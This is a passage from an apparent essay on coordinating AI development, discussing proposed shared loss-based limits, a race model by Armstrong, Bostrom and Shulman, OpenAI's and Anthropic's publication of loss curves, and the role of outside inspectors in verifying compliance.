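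Kaplan summarizes the proposal as a series of common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The teams that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe can't make such an agreement, so each must choose its safety level alone, and the more careful team risks losing to the other. Under an agreement, a developer that slows down needs some measurement of its rivals' progress to know that they have slowed down too.

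Wanting to slow down doesn't by itself make a company slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development even as the company sped up. Anthropic had said that it would expect its own measurements to change if companies coordinated on the pace. A company in a race would say this whether or not it was sincere, and only an actual agreement would test the claim.

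OpenAI's publication of its loss figures is also a small test of the unravelling argument. Every developer of large language models measures loss in training, so none can plausibly claim to have nothing to disclose, and Dye's reason for silence doesn't apply. After OpenAI published, people began to notice which developers hadn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their figures.

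Anthropic published its loss curve on December 4, twelve days after OpenAI. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" and wanted to collaborate on shared measures. This fits the unravelling argument, but it is only one case, and a company that wanted an agreement might have replied the same way without any pressure.

A shared measure could also redirect a race without slowing it. Kaplan warned that loss is easy to game and that limiting it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, whose gains loss doesn't capture. Mowshowitz agreed that loss misses at least half the picture, but thought it useful to publish even if companies' figures couldn't be compared at first, because each company's own trend is informative. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a common limit is harder to apply because a company that measures its loss on easier text would appear to reach the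 limit sooner than its rivals.

Outside inspectors could reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If other developers did the same, inspectors could confirm that each company was below an agreed limit without saying how far below. Rivals would then know that everyone was keeping the agreement, but not how close the race was. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing how close the race is can make the leading developer abandon safety.
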